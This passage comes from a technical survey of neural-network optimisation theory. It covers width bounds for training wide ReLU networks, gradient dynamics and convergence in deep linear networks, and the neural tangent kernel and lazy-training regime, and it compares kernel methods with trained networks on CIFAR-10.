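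The movement is spread over m neurons, so each one moves at most 4r/(γ√m). The share of neurons that switch on any one input is of the same order, and the proof needs it to be small enough for the coordinated movement to keep working. For a failure probability of ρ, this gives the explicit condition

m ≥ 4096r²/γ⁶, where r = (4/γ) · (√(2 log(12n/ρ)) + log(4/ε)).

With n = 50,000, ρ = 0.1 and a target loss of 0.01, the required width is about 8.8 × 10⁶/γ⁸. Doubling n increases it by only 2%, whereas it multiplies n⁶ by 64. The cost is the dependence on γ:

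| Margin γ | Width required |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the upper limit) | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 8.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/√n, or about 0.0045 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |

Ji and Telgarsky show that random labels can reduce the margin γ to order 1/√n. The factor 1/γ⁸ in the last row is then of order n⁴, so the required width is again polynomial in n. The margin can be much larger when the labels are strongly related to the inputs. They prove that it is at least of order 1/log n for a synthetic task in which the label depends on two coordinates and the others are noise. The width their bound requires can therefore be smaller for informative labels than for random ones, while the bound of Du and colleagues is the same for both.

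Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the width must grow polynomially with 1/γ for the network's gradients at initialisation to separate the two classes, and proofs of this type start from that separation. The number of steps in their theorem grows like 1/ε, compared with log(1/ε) in the theorems for squared error.

The proof for two-layer ReLU networks uses the fact that doubling the hidden weights doubles the output. In a network with L hidden layers, doubling all the hidden weights multiplies the output by 2^L, so Chen and colleagues instead compare the network with a linear model that uses the network's initial gradients as features. They take the best such model whose weights stay within a given distance of their initial values, and show that gradient descent reaches a training loss at most three times that model's loss.

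Earlier proofs for deep networks required the network to be almost exactly linear near its initialisation, but Chen and colleagues allow an approximation error of constant size. This is possible with the logistic loss because shifting an output by c multiplies the loss by at most e^c, so a small loss stays small. A constant error in the output would leave the squared error well above zero. Their result also holds when the linear model misclassifies a small share of the samples. Without any margin assumption, their bound on the width is n¹²L²². By analysing more finely which neurons switch on or off, Li and colleagues later reduced the margin-based bound by a factor of L⁶ (a million for ten layers), though it still contains 1/γ⁸.

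### Whether "polynomial" is informative

A polynomial in n is smaller than an exponential only when n is large enough. For example, n²⁴ exceeds 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 179. At n = 50,000 samples, n²⁴ is far smaller, with 113 digits compared with about 15,000 for 2ⁿ, but nobody could build a network of either size.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the size of their polynomials to a worst-case analysis of ReLU's kinks. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's results test this fairly directly, because they cover smooth activations and ReLU by similar methods. Their theorems require n² weights for smooth activations and n⁴/d² for ReLU. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion weights for smooth activations and 660 billion for ReLU, about 265 times as many.

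This supports the explanation, but ReLU can't account for all of n²⁴, since Zou and Gu need only n⁸ for the same kind of ReLU network. Better proofs have lowered the exponents so much that they are poor evidence of how much width training needs.

Worst-case hardness results leave open whether training on arbitrary labels could need a network of exponential size. The polynomial bounds rule this out for well-separated inputs, but they don't explain why 512 neurons are nearly enough for CIFAR-10. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Song and Yang ask whether a width of order n is enough, and whether n weights in total are enough. Polaczyk and Cyranka nearly answer the first question for random inputs, but none of the results in the table answers the second.

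### Language models with more tokens than weights

Developers usually train large language models on far more tokens than the models have parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens has one parameter for every hundred predictions, so it is not overparameterised relative to its training data. Bombari and colleagues note that their memorisation and convergence guarantees cannot generally hold when samples outnumber parameters, because there are too few parameters to fit all the samples.

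The margin-based theorems are a partial exception. The width they require grows only with log n, so if the margin stays fixed, a large enough training set would have more samples than the network has weights. But text violates the margin assumption whenever the same context is followed by different tokens. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows a small share of such samples, but they are common in language modelling. The theorem also covers fully connected networks with two classes, not transformers that choose among thousands of tokens.

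A model can be overparameterised for the dataset it is fine-tuned on. The larger LLaMA model that Wang and Gu fine-tuned had more than a million weights per example. However, the convergence theorems assume random initial weights, and this model started from pretrained ones.

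## What depth does in linear networks

The bounds for deep ReLU networks grow with depth, but adding a ReLU layer also changes which functions the network can compute, so its effect on training is hard to isolate. Researchers separate the two by removing the activation functions. The resulting linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_N · W_(N−1) ⋯ W₁ · x.

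The product W = W_N ⋯ W₁, called the end-to-end matrix, is a single linear map. In this section, N is the number of weight matrices, so an ordinary linear model has N = 1 and a network with two hidden layers has N = 3.

### More weights, the same functions

Three 100 by 100 matrices have 30,000 weights, but their product can compute only what a single matrix with 10,000 weights can. Only a narrow layer limits which linear functions the network can compute. A matrix stretches certain perpendicular input directions by factors called its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the narrowest layer has r neurons, the product of the weight matrices, W, has rank at most r. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) proves that the other widths don't affect the lowest possible squared error. This minimum equals the error of ordinary linear regression plus the sum of the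 squares of all but the r largest singular values of the regression's matrix of predictions.

Squared error is convex in W but not in the separate matrices. With two scalar weights and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have zero loss, while their midpoint has a loss of ½. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), the reason to study linear networks is that they share non-convexity, excess weights and nonlinear training dynamics with practical networks but are simple enough to analyse exactly. Unlike wide ReLU networks, linear networks generally can't fit arbitrary labels when samples outnumber input coordinates. Their global minimum loss is then above zero, and the theorems below bound the gap between the loss and that minimum.

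### Depth slows small weights and speeds up large ones

Suppose every layer is a single number, so that w = w₁w₂⋯w_N, and let ℓ(w) be the loss. Under gradient flow, each weight moves according to

dwⱼ/dt = −ℓ′(w) · (w/wⱼ),

where w/wⱼ is the product of the other weights. Multiplying both sides by wⱼ gives wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt = −w · ℓ′(w), which is the same for every layer. The left side is half the rate of change of wⱼ². The squares of all the weights therefore change at the same rate, and the difference between any two of them stays constant throughout training.

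A network is balanced if these differences are zero, so that all its weights have the same absolute value. Small starting weights are nearly balanced: if they are all about 0.01, the differences are about 0.0001, which hardly matters once the weights have grown to 1. By the chain rule, dw/dt = −ℓ′(w) · Σⱼ (w/wⱼ)². In a balanced network with positive w, each of the N terms in the sum equals w^(2−2/N), so

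dw/dt = −N · w^(2−2/N) · ℓ′(w).

A single weight would follow dw/dt = −ℓ′(w). Depth therefore multiplies the speed by N · w^(2−2/N), which is below 1 for small w and above 1 for large w. In the table, the loss is ½(w − 4)², and training starts at w = 0.01 and ends when w is within 1% of the target, 4.

| Layers N | Multiplier at w = 0.01 | Multiplier at w = 4 | Training time, gradient flow | Steps, with step size adjusted for depth |
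|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | about 45 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 8 | 1.3 | about 105 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 19 | 1.3 | about 245 |

If all three models use the same tiny step size, the deeper ones finish about 3.5 times sooner. But the multiplier at w = 4 is also the curvature of the loss there, and gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. The single weight can therefore use a step size 8 times as large as the two-layer network's and 19 times as large as the three-layer network's without diverging. In the last column, each model's step size is 0.1 divided by its curvature, and the order reverses. In this example, giving the single weight a larger step size would speed up training more than adding layers.

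### The same calculation for matrices

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, carried out this analysis for matrices. The conserved quantity for two adjacent layers is now a matrix, Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ, and the network is balanced if it is zero for every pair. All the layers then have the same nonzero singular values, equal to the N-th roots of those of W, and the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. This alignment simplifies the product, and the end-to-end matrix follows

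dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) · ∇ℓ(W) · (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N), with j running from 1 to N.

Gradient flow on a single matrix would follow −∇ℓ(W), and the extra factors rescale this gradient according to W's singular values. In a two-layer network, the part of the gradient that connects an input direction with singular value σ to an output direction with singular value τ is multiplied by σ + τ. W therefore changes faster along directions where its singular values are already large. The hidden widths don't appear in the equation.

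When the network has one output, W is a single row and the rule is simpler. It multiplies the whole gradient by ‖W‖^(2−2/N), and the component along W by a further factor of N. If W starts near zero, it roughly equals the total movement so far, so depth increases the step size as training proceeds and favours the direction already taken. Arora, Cohen and Hazan compare this to adaptive step sizes combined with momentum. They also prove that, for N > 2 and a loss whose gradient isn't zero at W = 0, the rescaled gradient isn't the gradient of any function of W, so no penalty term added to the loss could have the same effect.

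### How much of the speed-up a larger step size would give

Arora, Cohen and Hazan tested their claim that depth can accelerate training on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor measurements of 128 features each. With a step size of 0.001 for every model, deeper networks converged faster, and networks with hidden layers of 1 and 100 neurons behaved almost identically. But a shallow model might just need a larger step, so they then searched for the best step size for each model separately. Depth then made training slightly slower with squared error as the loss, as in the last column of the table, but still made it much faster with the fourth power of the error.

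A two-sample example explains the difference. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the labels are 10 and 1, and the loss is ¼(w₁ − 10)⁴ + ¼(w₂ − 1)⁴. One step of gradient descent multiplies an error Δ by 1 − ηΔ². The first error starts at about 10, so the step size η must be below 0.02 to avoid divergence. The second error starts at about 1, so it shrinks by less than 2% per step. Squared error avoids this problem because each step multiplies both errors by the same factor, 1 − η. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes how, in general, a step size small enough to be safe at the start is too small once the loss surface has flattened. In a two-layer network, the multiplier ‖W‖ rises to about 10 as w₁ nears its target, effectively making the later steps larger.

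For this kind of problem with two layers, Arora, Cohen and Hazan derive a speed-up of at least y₁/(4ε₁), where y₁ is the larger label and ε₁ is the starting size of w₁. The bound applies to a very favourable case, in which the starting weights are roughly proportional to the labels and the step size takes w₁ almost exactly to its target in one step.

No fixed step size reproduced the gain from depth on the fourth-power loss, but Adam trained the single-layer model considerably faster than gradient descent trained a deep network. A three-layer network trained with plain gradient descent did beat two other adaptive methods, AdaGrad and AdaDelta. Adding layers also sped up Adam, though that comparison used Adam's default step size for every model.

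The benefit disappears if the weights start small and the network is too deep. With four layers, training made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and with eight layers it still seemed stuck after 100,000. Both networks improved immediately when every weight matrix started near the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

### No bad local minima, but flat saddles

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that for squared error every local minimum of a linear network is a global minimum, whatever its depth and widths, and that all other critical points are saddles. The theorem needs only mild conditions on the data, such as linearly independent input features. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that every local minimum is also global for any convex, differentiable loss, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input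 and the output. If the loss is convex but not differentiable, local minima that are not global can exist.

Kawaguchi also showed that saddles become harder to escape with depth. With two weight matrices, the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle, but with three or more, some saddles have no downward curvature. For example, the loss ½(w₁⋯w_N − 1)² has a saddle where every weight is zero. If every weight moves from 0 to a small value s, the loss falls by about s^N. At s = 0.01, the drop is about 10⁻⁴ for two layers, 10⁻⁶ for three and 10⁻¹⁶ for eight.

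Gradient descent can stay near such a saddle for a very long time, so the landscape theorem gives no bound on training time. It also doesn't guarantee that training ends at a minimum. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, gives the example (w₁w₂ + 1)², where gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle at (0, 0) from any start with w₁ = w₂ > 0. This happens because the speed in the balanced equation falls to zero as w approaches zero, so w can never change sign.

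### Exponential time at width one

Shamir proved that when every layer has one neuron, gradient descent from a standard random start can need a number of steps exponential in the depth. At this width, the standard Xavier initialisation draws each weight independently with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights are Gaussian, each has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the product of 100 of them has an average absolute value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny. Most of the proof shows that the gradient remains tiny throughout a region around the start. The result holds with probability exponentially close to 1, even for step sizes exponentially large in the depth.

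Starting each weight close to 1 doesn't help if their product must reach a negative target such as −1. All the weights shrink together at first, and once they are well below 1 their product is exponentially small. It then takes exponentially many steps for one weight to cross zero, after which training finishes quickly. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for squared error, so training does finish in exponential time.

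The results for larger matrices were mixed. Shamir trained networks of 25 by 25 matrices, two to eight layers deep, to represent −I, the map that reverses every vector, with 50 runs for each setting. Training time appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation and when the matrices started very close to the identity, but not when they started with somewhat more noise around the identity. Further tests with other losses suggested that exponential time was not especially common. A matrix can move around the zero matrix, unlike a product of scalars, which has to pass through zero to change sign.

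### When training is provably fast

Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove fast convergence by ruling out the approach to zero. They transform the inputs so that their features are uncorrelated and equally large. Up to a constant, the loss is then ½‖W − Φ‖², where Φ is the best end-to-end matrix. They assume that the layers are approximately balanced and that the start satisfies

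‖W(0) − Φ‖ ≤ (smallest singular value of Φ) − c, for some c > 0.

This places the start closer to Φ than any matrix of lower rank. The loss never rises, so W never moves further from Φ, and its smallest singular value stays at or above c. The rescaling in the balanced equation then multiplies every part of the gradient by at least c^(2−2/N), so the loss shrinks at a linear rate. With the largest step size the theorem allows, the number of steps needed to reach error ε is

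6144 · N³ · (‖Φ‖/c)^(6−4/N) · log(ℓ(0)/ε), where ℓ(0) is the initial loss.

For three layers and c = ‖Φ‖/2, this is about 4 million times the logarithm, whereas the paper's three-layer experiments needed a few hundred steps from a good start. Training can fail if either assumption does not hold.

The theorem covers networks of width one, so width alone can't explain the difference from Shamir's result. For scalars, the initialisation condition requires w(0) to have the same sign as the target and an absolute value of at least c. Shamir's initialisations near 1 have the wrong sign for a target of −1. The Xavier initialisations are unbalanced, and the product of their weights is so small that c would have to be exponentially small.

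Arora, Golowich and colleagues also describe an exactly balanced random start, which draws the end-to-end matrix at random and then divides it among the layers by taking N-th roots of its singular values. For networks with one output, they prove that this start satisfies the theorem's conditions with constant probability. On the gas-sensor data, an eight-layer network with ordinary Gaussian weights converged only for a narrow range of starting sizes. Doubling all the weights multiplies the end-to-end matrix by 256 with eight layers but only by 8 with three. With the balanced start, the three-layer and eight-layer networks both converged quickly for nearly every size tried.

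Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, object that nobody uses this start in practice, and that with many inputs and outputs a random start almost never lies close enough to Φ. They prove that gradient descent converges from ordinary Gaussian starts if the width is at least of order N · r · κ³ · k, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming a target of moderate size. Here r is the rank of the input data, k is the number of outputs, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X is the matrix of inputs. As in the two-layer ReLU proof, they track the predictions through a Gram matrix, and the weights stay close to their starting values.

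The number of steps is of order κ · log(1/ε), the same as for ordinary linear regression. With N layers, each step changes the predictions about N times as much at a given step size, but the largest step size the theorem allows is N times smaller. These effects cancel, so the theorem gives no speed-up from depth for wide networks with squared error.

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) show in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* that Gaussian initialisation needs width that grows with depth. Multiplying a vector by an m × m Gaussian matrix, scaled to preserve the average squared length, lowers the average logarithm of the squared length by about 1/m. N layers therefore multiply the typical squared length by about e^(−N/m). For 1,000 layers, this factor is 0.37 at width 1,000 but about 10⁻⁴⁴ at width 10. They prove that if every width, including those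 of the input and output, is at most of order N^(1−γ) for some γ > 0, the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for exponentially many steps, where Y is the matrix of labels. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5‖Y‖².

Random orthogonal matrices avoid the shrinkage because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and a product of such matrices does the same. With this initialisation, the required width depends on the data but not on depth. At width one, orthogonal initialisation sets each weight to 1 or −1, and Shamir notes that training fails if the product of the weights has the wrong sign.

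| Result | Start | Width | Further condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Xavier, or close to 1 | 1 | target of the wrong sign, for starts close to 1 | exponential in N |
| Hu and colleagues | Gaussian | at most N^(1−γ) | none on the target | exponential in N^γ |
| Du and Hu | Gaussian | order N · r · κ³ · k | none on the target | κ · log(1/ε) |
| Hu and colleagues | orthogonal | independent of N | none on the target | κ · log(1/ε) |
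| Arora, Golowich and colleagues | balanced | at least the smaller of input and output | closer to Φ than any lower-rank matrix | N³ · (‖Φ‖/c)^(6−4/N) · log(1/ε) |

With Gaussian initialisation, whether training is fast or takes exponential time depends on the network's width relative to its depth. These theorems cover full gradient descent, while *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) analyses SGD.

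### A bias towards low rank

The balanced equation also implies that a deep network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and equally large, and that the singular directions of W match those of Φ. Each singular value σ of W then moves towards its target s independently:

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2−2/N) · (s − σ).

Suppose two directions have targets 4 and 1 and both start at 0.01. When the first reaches 2, the second has reached 0.50 in a single-layer model, but only 0.04 with two layers and 0.02 with three. At this point the deep network's end-to-end matrix is close to rank one, and the second direction grows later. A smaller starting value widens the gap.

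If the data determine W completely and training continues, networks of every depth reach the same matrix, and only the order of learning differs. If many matrices fit the data, a deep network initialised near zero may fit the data with a few large singular values before the others have grown. The resulting bias towards low rank comes from gradient descent and the small initialisation, since the network can also represent full-rank matrices.

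### Very deep residual networks

A linear network initialised near the identity is a linear version of a residual network. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) shows that such a network can pass signals well and still have a difficult loss surface. If each of N blocks adds a correction of at most K/N times its input, the whole network stretches vectors by at most a constant factor, as in the residual networks that Du's group studied. If N > K, every vector also keeps at least a fraction (1 − K/N)^N of its length, and this fraction stays away from zero as N grows. Backpropagated gradients therefore neither explode nor vanish as blocks are added.

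His example, which he credits to Raphaël Barboni, uses matrices that rotate and scale the plane, which is equivalent to multiplying by a complex number z. If all eight blocks share the same z, the network multiplies its input by (1 + z/8)⁸. If the target is a pure rotation, this product matches it at eight values of z, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 8 around z = −8. At the centre, the product is zero and the loss has a saddle. Halfway from the saddle to a minimum, the product is only (½)⁸, or 0.4%, of its target size. With 32 blocks, this fraction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The loss has no bad local minima, but the region around the saddle becomes extremely flat as depth grows.

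The identity start, z = 0, and the minima are equally far from the saddle. As the number of blocks grows, the product approaches e^z, which is never zero, and the saddle moves to infinity. The flat region may therefore do little harm to networks that start at the identity.

Other recent work also finds well-behaved limits at infinite depth. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) derives an explicit equation for the end-to-end matrix of an infinitely deep linear residual network, the counterpart of the balanced equation for finite N. *On the stability of learning* (2026) studies linear networks with one neuron per hidden layer, near solutions in which all the weights are equal. There, depth changes the instability threshold only mildly, and can raise or lower it depending on the target. This doesn't conflict with Shamir's theorem, which concerns how long training takes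 to get near a solution.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

ReLU networks have a weaker form of the conservation law. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Therefore, under gradient flow, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant for each hidden neuron. Linear networks conserve a whole matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, which makes their end-to-end equation possible. A ReLU network has no single end-to-end matrix, because different inputs activate different neurons.

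Some practical lessons from linear networks have carried over to nonlinear ones in experiments. Arora, Golowich and colleagues used their balanced start, ignoring the nonlinearity, for a ReLU network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, and training was faster and more stable. Arora, Cohen and Hazan replaced both fully connected weight matrices in a small convolutional network with products of two matrices. This added about 15% to the number of weights without letting the network represent any new functions, but training sped up considerably, even after they varied the step size. They expect the effect to depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which orthogonal starts made very deep nonlinear networks train orders of magnitude faster. They suggest that their theorem explains this, since those networks were close to linear at the start.

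A similar low-rank bias appears in nonlinear networks. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), a deep ReLU network with very small starting weights first has to escape the saddle at zero, and its deeper layers are biased towards low rank during this escape.

The landscape theorem does not carry over to ReLU networks. Kawaguchi extended it to them only by assuming that each path through the network is active at random, independently of the input and the weights, and then averaging over this randomness. In a real ReLU network, the input and the weights determine which paths are active, and bad local minima exist at every width. The exponential lower bound does not apply to wide ReLU networks either, since Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that width and training time polynomial in depth are enough for them.

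## Training that stays close to the initial weights

The convergence proofs for wide ReLU networks all rely on the weights staying near their random starting values. Near those values, the network behaves almost like a linear model, which is why the proofs work. Practical networks often leave this regime, and image classifiers are usually more accurate when they do.

### The linear approximation

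Suppose training changes the starting weights W₀ by V. To first order, the network's output on an input x becomes

f(W₀ + V; x) ≈ f(W₀; x) + ⟨∇f(W₀; x), V⟩,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in V, though usually not in x. It is a linear model with one feature per weight, given by that weight's entry in the starting gradient, and training never changes these features. In the near-initialisation regime, the network stays close to this linear model until training ends. Any differentiable model does so for the first few steps.

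The linear model's predictions depend on its features only through their inner products, which are the values of the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(W₀; x), ∇f(W₀; x′)⟩. If every output starts at zero and gradient flow minimises the squared error, the final prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the NTK values between x and each training input, H is the Gram matrix and y is the list of labels. This method is kernel regression. In the earlier example of two inputs at 60 degrees, H has ½ on its diagonal and ⅙ off it. A new input halfway between them has an NTK value of 0.36 with each. If both labels are 1, the formula predicts 1.08 for the new input, and if they are 1 and −1, it predicts 0.

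### From infinite to finite width

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that the approximation becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, one after another. In this limit, the NTK at random initialisation approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial weights and biases. If the activation function is smooth, the NTK also stays constant over any fixed training time. Gradient descent then acts directly on the predictions, and the squared error is convex in the predictions even though it is not convex in the weights.

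Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved bounds for finite-width ReLU networks with one output and L hidden layers of width m. If every hidden weight matrix stays within a small distance ω of its initial value in spectral norm, then with high probability the output's gradient and the NTK each change by a relative amount of at most order ω^(1/3)L³, ignoring logarithms. The output differs from its linear approximation by at most order L³ω^(4/3)√m.

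In their convergence theorem, ω is at most a polynomial in n and 1/δ, divided by √m. With ω this small, the bounds on all three errors shrink like m^(−1/6) for fixed data and depth, so reducing the bounds tenfold takes a network a million times wider.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression when trained to convergence by gradient flow. The network's output is scaled down so that it starts near zero. If the width exceeds a polynomial in n, L, 1/λ₀ and 1/ε, then with high probability the network's prediction on any given new input is within ε of the kernel regression formula. The network therefore generalises only as well as kernel regression does.

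### How tiny changes add up

Very small changes to the weights can change every prediction because there are so many weights. For example, in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' network with a width of 10,000, the last hidden matrix has 100 million entries, each with a typical initial size of 0.014, and the output starts at about 1. If each entry changes by about 10⁻⁶, or 0.007% of its size, always in the direction that raises the output on one particular input, these changes add up to a noticeable increase in that output.

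The previous layer's 10,000 activations, about half of which are zero, sum to about 56, so the input to each neuron in the last layer changes by only about 0.00006. About 5,000 of these neurons are active, and each passes its change through an output weight with an average size of 0.8, so the output rises by about 0.2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.00007. If the gradients for the n training samples are linearly independent, some combination of n coordinated changes corrects every prediction at once.

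Jacot and colleagues point out that individual neurons' activations barely change in wide networks, but their collective change is significant and lets the lower layers contribute to learning. St-Arnaud and colleagues object to the name "lazy training" because whole hidden layers do move away from their starting values, even as the width goes to infinity. With Jacot's scaling, each of m neurons changes by about 1/√m, so the vector of their activations moves a distance of about 1 at any width. The norm of that vector grows like √m, so its relative change vanishes as m grows and the NTK stays constant.

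### The role of output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that this behaviour comes from the scale of a model's output and has little to do with neural networks as such. They compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the model's gradient changes. For squared error, the model stays near its linear approximation if

(initial error) × (second derivative of the output) / (gradient of the output)²

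is much smaller than 1, where each factor stands for the size of that quantity at the starting weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio falls like 1/α. The initial output must be zero or close to it, since otherwise the initial error grows with α too.

A model with a single weight can show the effect. Let f(x) = α(e^(wx) − 1), with w starting at 0, and train it on one sample, x = 1 with label 3. For every α, training reaches zero loss at w = log(1 + 3/α). The linear approximation of f around w = 0 is αwx.

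| Scale α | Change in w | Change in the gradient at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 300% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 30% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3% | 6.09 |
| Linear approximation | 3/α | none | 6 |

With α = 1 the trained model computes 4^x − 1, and with α = 100 it is nearly the straight line 3x. Both fit the sample exactly but differ elsewhere.

Chizat and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any differentiable model whose initial output is zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by order 1/α, and the outputs differ from the linear model's by the same order. If the model has enough weights to fit any labels near its start, training with a large α also converges to zero loss at a linear rate, as in the theorems for wide networks. With too few weights, training can end in a local minimum that is not global.

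Width matters here because it affects the scale. For a two-layer network that multiplies the sum of its m neurons by a factor s, the ratio above is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). Du and colleagues use s = 1/√m, so this bound goes to zero as the network widens. With s = 1/m, the bound stays at order 1, and a network can keep learning features at any width.

Chizat and colleagues acknowledge that standard initialisation leads to the regime as all the layers widen, and that very wide networks with more than two layers essentially need this initialisation to keep their gradients from exploding or vanishing. But they claim that the networks that perform well are far from this limit.

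### Linearised networks in experiments

They first tested this on synthetic data, using a target network with three neurons. They trained a network with 50 neurons on 1,000 samples with 100 coordinates each. Increasing the size of its starting weights, which has the same effect as increasing α, raised the test loss until it levelled off at the linear model's loss. In a separate test, widening the network raised the test loss when s = 1/√m, but the loss stayed fairly close to zero when s = 1/m.

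They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with α between 1 and 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped as α grew and then levelled off. To give the linearised models a better chance of performing well, they also widened VGG-11 eightfold and a residual network sevenfold.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
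| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised models failed to fit even the training data, although they had far more weights than samples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the NTK's eigenvalues, most of which were at least ten times smaller than the largest few, so most of the error decayed very slowly. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from unfinished training rather than from fixed features. Two other linear methods that don't learn features reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

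### Exact kernels against trained networks

Kernel regression avoids slow training by solving for the final predictions directly. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. On CIFAR-10, their best kernel, for an 11-layer network that averages its features over the whole image before classifying, reached 77.4% accuracy. A trained network of the same design, 1,024 channels wide, reached 82.9%. Neither used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Without the averaging step, the kernel was more accurate than the trained network at depths of three, four and six layers, and less accurate at 11 and 21.

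Later kernels were much more accurate. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered images and reached 91.2% accuracy. The table combines the results they collected, those of Arora and colleagues, and a result from 2024.

| Year | Kernel | Kernel's test accuracy | Comparable trained network |
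|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | exact NTK, 11 layers | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| 2020 | ensemble, augmented data | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| 2020 | ten-layer "Myrtle" design, mirrored images | 89.8% | 96.0% |
| 2023 | tuned Myrtle design, twentyfold data | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| 2024 | kernel that learns from the data | 94.5% | about 95% |

In 2019, the gap between the kernel and a trained network with the same architecture was about 5 points. The 2023 gap is about the same size, but at much higher accuracy. Comparing the 2019 kernel's 77% with the best trained network's 96% would overstate the accuracy lost by staying close to the initial weights, since the two also differ in architecture and data augmentation. Not all the kernels in the table are NTKs. Some are derived from infinitely wide networks in other ways, but those from before 2024 are all fixed before training.

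The last row comes from *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024). Their model has a Gram matrix at each layer instead of the usual weights and neurons. It adjusts these matrices during training, so it learns which images to treat as similar. An earlier version reached 92.7%, and adding random noise to the matrices and training for longer raised this to 94.5%. Milsom and colleagues conclude that kernel methods can match neural networks on such tasks if they can learn representations. The comparison supports that view but doesn't isolate the effect of learning representations, because the earlier version improved on 91.2% by only 1.5 points, while the noise and longer training added another 1.8.

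### How much the kernel changes

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) directly measured how the NTK changes during training. They calculated its Gram matrix at different times and defined the distance between two of these matrices as one minus their cosine similarity. This distance is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other, so it ignores changes in overall scale.

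In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate. To test whether these changes were useful, Fort and colleagues trained the full network up to some point, replaced it with its linear approximation there, and continued training. After three or four epochs, the learned kernel outperformed the initial NTK by a factor of three. Switching after 15% to 45% of the training time gave the same performance as training the full network throughout. They found similar results for several other convolutional networks.

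These networks therefore left the near-initialisation regime early. The overview *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as common in practice, and explains that when the initial kernel suits the task poorly, a kernel that adapts to the task can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Zhu also cautions that the regime doesn't describe feature learning in practical networks.

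### Large steps and the edge of stability

The convergence theorems for gradient descent use a step size small enough for the loss to fall at every step. On a quadratic loss, as with the linear networks above, gradient descent diverges once the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. With a curvature of 20, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8 for η = 0.09, so the weights oscillate but converge, and by −1.2 for η = 0.11, so they diverge. With many weights, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, known as the sharpness, and the threshold is a sharpness of 2/η.

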